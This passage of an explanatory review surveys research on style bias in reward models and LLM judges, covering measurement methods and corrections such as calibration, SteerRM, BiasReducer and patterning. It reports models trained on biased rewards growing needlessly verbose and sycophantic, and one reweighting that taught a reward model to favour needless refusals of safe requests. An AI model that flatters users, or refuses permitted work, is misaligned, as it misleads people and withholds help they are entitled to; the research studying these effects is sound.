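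For leading reward models from 2024, the naive estimate of length's effect was much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The developers of one of the models had tried to remove the length bias of an earlier one. By RATE's estimate, they reduced the bias by less than the naive comparison suggested, and they may have made the model penalise complexity.

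This result depends on what counts as length. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and a rewriter that follows this instruction can do little except pad. The small effect therefore means that padding raised these reward models' scores only slightly. The fuller explanations that long answers usually contain may still have raised scores a good deal, as the high correlations Singhal and colleagues found between length and reward suggest.

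### What a second rewrite cannot cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward must be a sum of separate effects, so that a typo lowers it as much in a long answer as in a short one. Corrected typos fit the first assumption well, but lost information does not. If GPT-4o drops a useful detail whenever it shortens an answer and adds one whenever it lengthens an answer, the long version always has more detail, and RATE counts the value of that detail as an effect of length.

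Traits of writing often change together in this way. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to answer in one of twelve styles, and had an LLM judge compare each answer with one written without a style request. When the models were asked to be concise, the judge found their answers more expert than the ordinary ones only 25.6% of the time and more helpful 23.2% of the time. Asking for efficiency also shortened the answers, but the judge found these more expert 37.8% of the time and more helpful 33.8% of the time.

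Asking for both concision and expertise did not solve the problem. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B only to be concise, the judge found its answers more concise than its ordinary ones 81% of the time and more expert 28% of the time. When they asked the model to be both concise and expert, its answers were judged more expert 71% of the time but more concise only 48% of the time, so they were no more concise than its ordinary answers.

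The study gives good reason to doubt that an instruction about one trait will leave the others unchanged. It doesn't show that readers find concise answers less expert, because the answers were written from scratch rather than rewritten, so their content could also differ. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, may also treat length as a sign of expertise.

Some attributes also make no sense for some answers. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading a sample of the rewrites before trusting the estimates.

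### Taking out bold, lists, links and emoji

Formatting should be easier to isolate than length, because a rewriter can often remove it without touching the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers containing a particular pattern, such as bold text, and removed it to create 200 pairs of answers with and without each pattern. The table shows how often several preference models chose the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half. A model that ignored the pattern would score about 50%, give or take 7 points.

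| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Links | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| Zephyr (DPO model) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the models strongly favoured bold text but disagreed about everything else. FsfairX nearly always rejected emoji, while Skywork-Critic nearly always chose them. A single correction for "formatting" would therefore be wrong for most of these models. The preference for links is harder to call a bias, because removing a link can remove a source the reader may want.

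As with Soumik's pairs, a high percentage here doesn't show that the effect is large, because nothing else differs between the two answers that could decide the verdict. ArmoRM's 98% could come from a bonus too small to matter between answers of different quality, or from one large enough to outweigh a factual error. Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but individual cases don't show how often this happens.

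They also measured how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a training set, then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the pattern. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on the matched pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold version | Chose list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
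| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, a few hundred pairs were enough to produce a strong preference. One likely reason is that no other pairs contained the pattern, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in the pattern. In an ordinary dataset, where formatted answers sometimes lose, the same pairs would probably have less influence.

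Language models trained with the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was greater when the reward model kept scoring the language model's newest answers during training. One round of this with 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as training on a fixed set three times as large.

### Giving the worse answer the better style

Researchers can test whether a style preference is strong enough to change a judge's verdict by giving the preferred style to the worse of two answers. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in JudgeBiasBench, a test of twelve biases that starts with pairs of answers for which human annotators had already chosen the better one. For length and formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the attribute from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The bias sensitivity rate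 is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge or reward model | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% |

The newer Skywork model did better than its predecessor, as it did on RM-Bench. Accuracy on the original pairs did not reliably predict how often correct verdicts were reversed. Another reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B was as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2, at 83%, but style and similar cues reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 11.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2.

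A verdict can reverse without bias, because rewriting both answers can change how good they seem and judges are somewhat inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues counted reversals in both directions across all the biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, so the added cues clearly made it less accurate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so its accuracy over the 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 percentage points, although its overall sensitivity rate was 10.2%.

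The way Zhou and colleagues filtered the pairs makes both figures harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassessed every rewritten pair, and they kept only those on which its choice still matched the human choice, which left 291 of 500 pairs for length and 304 of 500 for formatting. The rewriting must have spoiled the better answer in some of the discarded pairs. In others, the formatting may have biased Gemini's own choice, since Soumik found that it strongly favours markdown. If so, the test lost some of its hardest items. The filter is also more likely to keep pairs whose better answer is easy to recognise after the rewriting, which would increase the number of reversals from wrong to right.

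### A paraphrase as a control

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used a paraphrase to account for the effect of rewriting itself. Their test, SciStyleBench, measures how LLM judges score research ideas. It contains 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, each in 15 versions. Three of these are the original, a paraphrase and a plain version. Five change only the rhetoric, for instance by sounding more confident or stressing novelty. Three change the substance, by hollowing out the idea, adding a logical flaw or enriching it. The other four combine several of these changes. The test doesn't cover markdown, but the same design would work for formatting.

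Their style bias index is the average absolute difference between a judge's score for a restyled idea and its score for the paraphrase. (The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, but that score cancels out.) DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the restyled idea and the paraphrase, so they should share most of its habits, much like the two rewrites in RATE. Unlike RATE, the index ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation in the scores adds to it instead of averaging out. A judge with no consistent preference would still get a positive index.

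Four general-purpose judges had an average index of 0.566 points. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, but that is hard to call a bias because clarity depends on how someone writes. The 0.702-point shift in feasibility scores is more worrying, since confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the judges gave higher scores to versions with better substance. On average, they did so in only 50.4% of comparisons. Equal scores count as failures, so this rate doesn't mean the judges were guessing. Results also varied widely between judges. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 86% of comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B in only 2%. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, received a fixed set of background papers, its style bias index was only 0.078 because it gave nearly everything the same score, and it never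 scored the better version higher.

Changes in style also affected which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues restyled all 600 ideas, membership of the top five changed by 4.6% and of the top thirty by 15.9%. Some of this may be due to changes in substance rather than style. People who checked a sample of the rewrites found that about 93% preserved the substance, but only 87.5% did in the most heavily promoted version, which combined grand vision, novelty and practical promise.

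### What people choose when the content is the same

Unlike these tests, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people share the models' preferences. It gave the same rewritten pairs to people, four reward models and three LLM judges. The researchers used RATE's double rewrite to exaggerate five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Each attribute had 100 questions. For the first four, three people recruited online judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were too technical.

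- **Length:** reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- **Structure:** reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so equally often.
- **Jargon:** reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%.
- **Vagueness:** reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.
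- **Flattery:** people chose the flattering version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, but LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

Models and people can favor an attribute at similar rates but disagree about individual pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice differed from the human majority. Across all five attributes, the rate was 39.4%. It was about 13–15% for structure but over 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges who independently chose jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the reward models matched the human majority on jargon no more often than expected by chance.

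Some of the disagreement arises because the people disagreed with each other. Their agreement score on length was 71.9%, where a unanimous verdict counts as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Even a perfect model of the average reader would often differ from the majority of three people.

People usually preferred the shorter version in these pairs, which is the opposite of what arena votes suggest. The most likely explanation is that arena voters reward the extra content that tends to come with length, while the longer versions here mainly added words. The rewrites did add some content, though. In the paper's sample pair, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. It also uses much heavier language than the original, and people may have disliked that more than the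 length.

The vagueness example has a similar problem. The specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. A reward model biased toward structure might score the vague answer higher because of its layout. Rewriting twice doesn't remove this difference, because each rewrite adds or removes the labels along with the vagueness.

The result for structure is the most important one for style control, because it suggests that people like organised answers even when the facts are the same. It rests on 95 usable pairs, and participants were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made layout matter more to them than to someone who just wants an answer. It is also unclear exactly what the plain versions looked like, because where the paper's appendix should give the instruction for removing structure, it gives the one for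 removing flattery, probably by mistake.

Other evidence from people is limited. Soumik's two annotators favoured markdown only slightly, far less than people favoured structure here, but the studies differ in many ways, and "more structured" can mean a better order as well as more bullets. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of human and LLM judges that found a bias towards attractive formatting. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting, but often preferred the original or had no clear preference. That study changed the wording, so it provides little evidence about headers or bold text.

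## Reducing a reward model's dependence on style and measuring the result

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose structured answers as often as reward models did, but chose longer or jargon-filled versions much less often. To bring a reward model's preferences closer to people's, developers can adjust its output scores, edit the model or change its training data. On RM-Bench, a correction that only weakens a preference for rich style should raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy. A correction that also improves the model's judgement of content should raise Normal accuracy too.

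### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

The simplest correction adjusts the rewards without changing the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats each reward as the sum of a part for quality and a part that depends only on length. It estimates the length part from the rewards that answers of that length usually get, then subtracts it.

As an invented example, suppose a reward model gives the three-hundred-word answer about Everest 2.2 and the correct one-sentence answer 1.1. Answers as long as the first average 2.0, and answers as short as the second average 0.5. Subtracting these averages leaves the long answer with 0.2 and the short one with 0.6, so the correct answer now scores higher.

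Huang and colleagues estimate the expected reward with locally weighted regression. For each answer, the method takes other answers of similar length, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line through their rewards. The expected reward is the line's value at the answer's length. The method repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards are far from the line. It needs no information about which answers people preferred, and it can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on a single processor.

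The subtraction is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average. In the example, long answers score 1.5 higher than short ones. If 1.0 of that reflects better content, the method should have subtracted only 0.5 from the long answer's lead, and the long answer would still have won. Calibration compares all the long answers with all the short ones, the naive comparison that Reber and colleagues found overstates the effect of length.

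Calibration combined with a flat penalty of 0.001 per character nevertheless raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. The flat penalty also helped on its own, so part of the gain may mean only that most of these models favoured length too much for this particular test. Calibrating for the number of list items instead of length raised the average by 1.86 points.

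Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.293 to 0.023. This mainly confirms that the subtraction worked, because the method removes the part of the reward that length predicts in the same answers. Calibration also reversed few verdicts for reward models with little length preference, which is more informative. A flat length penalty adapts less well to different reward models, since 0.001 per character may be a lot for one and almost nothing for another whose rewards cover a wider range.

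Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models with a strong length preference to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval's instructions. Calibration brought these rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, about as well as AlpacaEval's own length control did. The regression behind AlpacaEval's length control needs the identity of the model that wrote each answer, while calibration needs only the lengths and rewards.

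### Switching off the features that respond to markdown

Calibration can't distinguish padding from explanation because it uses only an answer's length and reward. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the reward model processes the text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the activity in one layer of a model into a large set of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, and one in the study responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

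The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 pairs of answers, each with one markdown version and one plain version in the same words.
2. The researchers measure how much more active each feature is on the markdown versions. They pick the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set these ten features to zero, translate the result back into the layer's ordinary activity, and let the model continue.

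Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for all six reward models in their main test. The autoencoders reproduced the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers, probably because reward training had changed the later layers. This was enough because most of the markdown features were in the second to fourth layers.

On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. Normal accuracy fell for all six models, in some cases by only a few tenths of a point. Some of that loss may come from the translation, which changes rewards slightly even if no feature is set to zero.

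Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit without the autoencoder. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the markdown and plain versions, then subtracted that average from its activity on every answer. For Skywork's 2024 reward model, this raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, a far larger gain than SteerRM's. But Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal from 74.9% to 54.0%, so the edited model strongly preferred plain answers and was barely better than chance at picking correct ones.

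A milder version of the same problem occurred when the researchers reused the features found in Skywork's model on other reward models. For one trained by the Tülu project, Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Features chosen for the Tülu model itself had raised Hard only to 44.2% but had hardly changed Normal.

### Editing the final layer

SteerRM corrects one preference that its designers specify in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares corrections for seven attributes and chooses among them for each new set of answers. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user).

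A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward. BiasReducer changes only these weights, w.

To find out how h represents each attribute, the researchers train a small encoder on 53,678 preference pairs. They train one of its outputs to represent length, for example, by making it track differences in word count and change in the right direction when a rewriter lengthens or shortens an answer. A separate output captures changes common to all the rewrites, such as the polish that RATE was designed to cancel.

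For each attribute, they then calculate C, the direction in which h tends to change as the attribute increases, and adjust the weights:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w·C measures how much the reward rises in that direction. Setting λ to 1 removes the linear link between the reward and the encoder's measure of the attribute, and a λ above 1 reverses it. For each attribute, BiasReducer uses the λ that changes rewards the most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 other preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

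Given a new set of answers, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the rewards follow them and how much each edit would change the rewards. The stronger version combines up to four edits. The selection uses the answers and their rewards but not the preferences.

The two-point limit on lost accuracy has a large effect. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, a single edit with λ set to 1 raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy by 22.8 points, but BiasReducer selected a weaker edit that raised it by 9.2 points. The stronger edit must have exceeded the limit.

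### Arena votes for the shorter answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, including after further training on extra preference pairs designed to reduce bias.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
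| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The researchers built Arena-StyleConflict from the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025. They kept English conversations with a single exchange, no code and a clear winner. From these they selected 1,000 pairs of answers in which the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A reward model is correct on a pair when it ranks the voter's choice higher.

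On pairs where a person preferred the shorter answer, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, one that always chose the longer would score 0%, and guessing would give about 50%. The five original models scored between 20.3% and 50.7%, so the lowest-scoring one chose the longer answer in about four out of five of these pairs.

That is strong evidence that the reward model favors longer answers, but this preference could still match what most voters want. Suppose 60% of voters would choose the longer answer in each of 100 pairs, and each pair gets one vote. About 40 votes go to the shorter answer, and the benchmark keeps only those pairs. A reward model that predicted the majority every time would be wrong on all of them, although it would agree with about 60 of the original 100 votes. Adding the pairs in which voters chose the longer answer would show how many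 correct verdicts the model loses when it is corrected for length.

RM-Bench Hard and JudgeBiasBench have the same limitation, so a reward model could improve on all three benchmarks just by giving richly styled responses lower scores. BiasReducer went past neutral in at least one case. For the smallest of the five models, the length edit selected on Arena-StyleConflict had a λ of 1.5, which by itself turns a reward for length into a penalty. Liu, Miao and colleagues do not report Easy or Normal accuracy, so their results can't show whether the edited models judge content better.

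### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues try to correct the preference with a method they call patterning. They give some training pairs more weight and others less, then retrain the reward model.

They first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs. To find out which pairs had encouraged the style preference, they made many small random changes to the trained model and recorded its error on each training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If the error on a pair tends to rise and fall with the error on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the model's performance on Hard.

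Wang and colleagues then aimed to increase the error on Easy and reduce it on Normal and Hard. A matrix calculation gives the smallest change in the training weights that should achieve this, at least for small changes. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers when training the new model.

Averaged over five training runs, Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. Results varied widely by domain.

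| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety: should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Safety: should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |

In chat, the reward model almost completely lost its preference for more richly styled answers, while its ability to spot errors in answers of the same style hardly changed. Neither the preference nor the ability changed in code.

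The damage was greatest on safe requests that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a helpful answer more than twice as long as the rejected refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them, which taught the model to favour needless refusals. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained the model, Easy accuracy on the alarming-sounding requests fell by 13 points instead of 44. Overall Normal accuracy returned to 70.7%, and the gain on Hard remained.

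A second version of patterning used fifteen targets, one for each of three levels in each of five categories. It avoided the collapse on harmless requests, and Normal accuracy in chat rose from 73.2% to 77.7%, which suggests better judgement. But it reversed 18% of the training pairs, and its overall gain on Hard was smaller.

The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised the Hard score of other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids having to estimate the effect of every training pair again, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

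### A weaker preference or better judgement

The last column of the table gives the gap between Easy and Hard in log-odds, as a rough measure of the style preference. A negative number means a preference for plainer answers.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy − Hard in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 2.2 → 1.4 |
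| Subtracting the average difference, Skywork's 2024 model | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 | 2.2 → −2.8 |
| Patterning, three targets | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 2.3 → 0.8 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 2.3 → 1.4 |

Patterning with three targets removed about two-thirds of the style preference without improving accuracy on Normal. Its 14-point gain on Hard therefore comes almost entirely from a weaker style preference. The same is true of SteerRM's smaller gain. Patterning with fifteen targets raised accuracy on Normal by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.5, so it is uncertain whether even that version improved the model's judgement overall.

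Better training data made Skywork's reward models much better at recognising correct answers, but they kept most of their style preference. Weakening that preference is still useful for training, because even a small bonus for length can determine which of two equally correct answers scores higher.

### Language models trained with corrected rewards

Huang and colleagues tested reward calibration in DPO training. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and high- and low-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected examples. Calibrating the rewards before choosing these examples raised the trained models' length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, and largely kept their answers from getting longer. Shorter answers alone probably don't explain the higher win rates, because telling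 a model to be concise usually lowers its length-controlled win rate.

Training also lowered the models' average scores on eight standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. One Gemma model's average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with uncalibrated rewards. Calibration and the flat length penalty both reduced these losses.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, using one reward model before and after BiasReducer edited it. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of answers to 100 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length or formatting. It separately marked answers that were needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

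| Language model | Reward model | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

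Training with the original reward model made Qwen's answers 57 words longer and needlessly verbose much more often, with almost no gain in quality. Training with the edited reward model avoided most of that increase and led to slightly better answers. Llama's answers were of the same quality with either reward model, but the edited one made needless verbosity less common than before training.

With 100 prompts, the reductions in verbosity are probably real, but the differences in quality could easily be due to chance. The experiment used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had improved most on Arena-StyleConflict, so the effect may be smaller for other reward models. The judge was instructed to disregard the same kinds of style that the edits target. No people rated the answers, so it is unknown whether readers would prefer the shorter ones.

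The edits also helped without any further training. When the reward model picked the best of 256 answers from Qwen, the chosen answers averaged 228 words after the edits and 265 before, with almost identical judged quality (4.97 and 4.96).

### Tuning a correction on the benchmark that scores it

Patterning's results on RM-Bench are partly circular, because Wang and colleagues used the model's errors on RM-Bench to calculate the training weights and then measured the improvement on the same comparisons. They also tried several targets and strengths and selected from the results.

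The researchers checked the result on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with different prompts and answers. Accuracy there fell from 77.4% to 76.0% with three targets and to 73.1% with fifteen. The fifteen-target version had the better overall RM-Bench score but the worse RewardBench 2 score, as one would expect if the extra targets had partly fitted the training data to RM-Bench. The check was not fully independent, because the researchers had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

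An experiment with SteerRM suggests roughly how much more a correction can improve accuracy when it is built using the test's own answers. On Skywork's 2024 model, Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points when Sun and colleagues identified the markdown features from their own 500 pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, it rose by 13.2 points when the features came from RM-Bench's answers.

BiasReducer also uses the test answers, though not the preferences between them, to select its edits. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing BiasReducer with a single edit chosen in advance from other data. The edit chosen in advance did slightly better on RM-Bench Hard, gaining 6.6 points against BiasReducer's 6.2, but did worse on Arena-StyleConflict (10.1 against 15.7) and JudgeBiasBench (1.0 against 6.0).

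Developers can legitimately do the same with answers to their own prompts, and about 100 pairs are usually enough to select the same edit as the full set. But Liu, Miao and colleagues kept the edits fixed while the language model's answers changed during reinforcement learning, so the edits that suited the first answers may not have suited the last.
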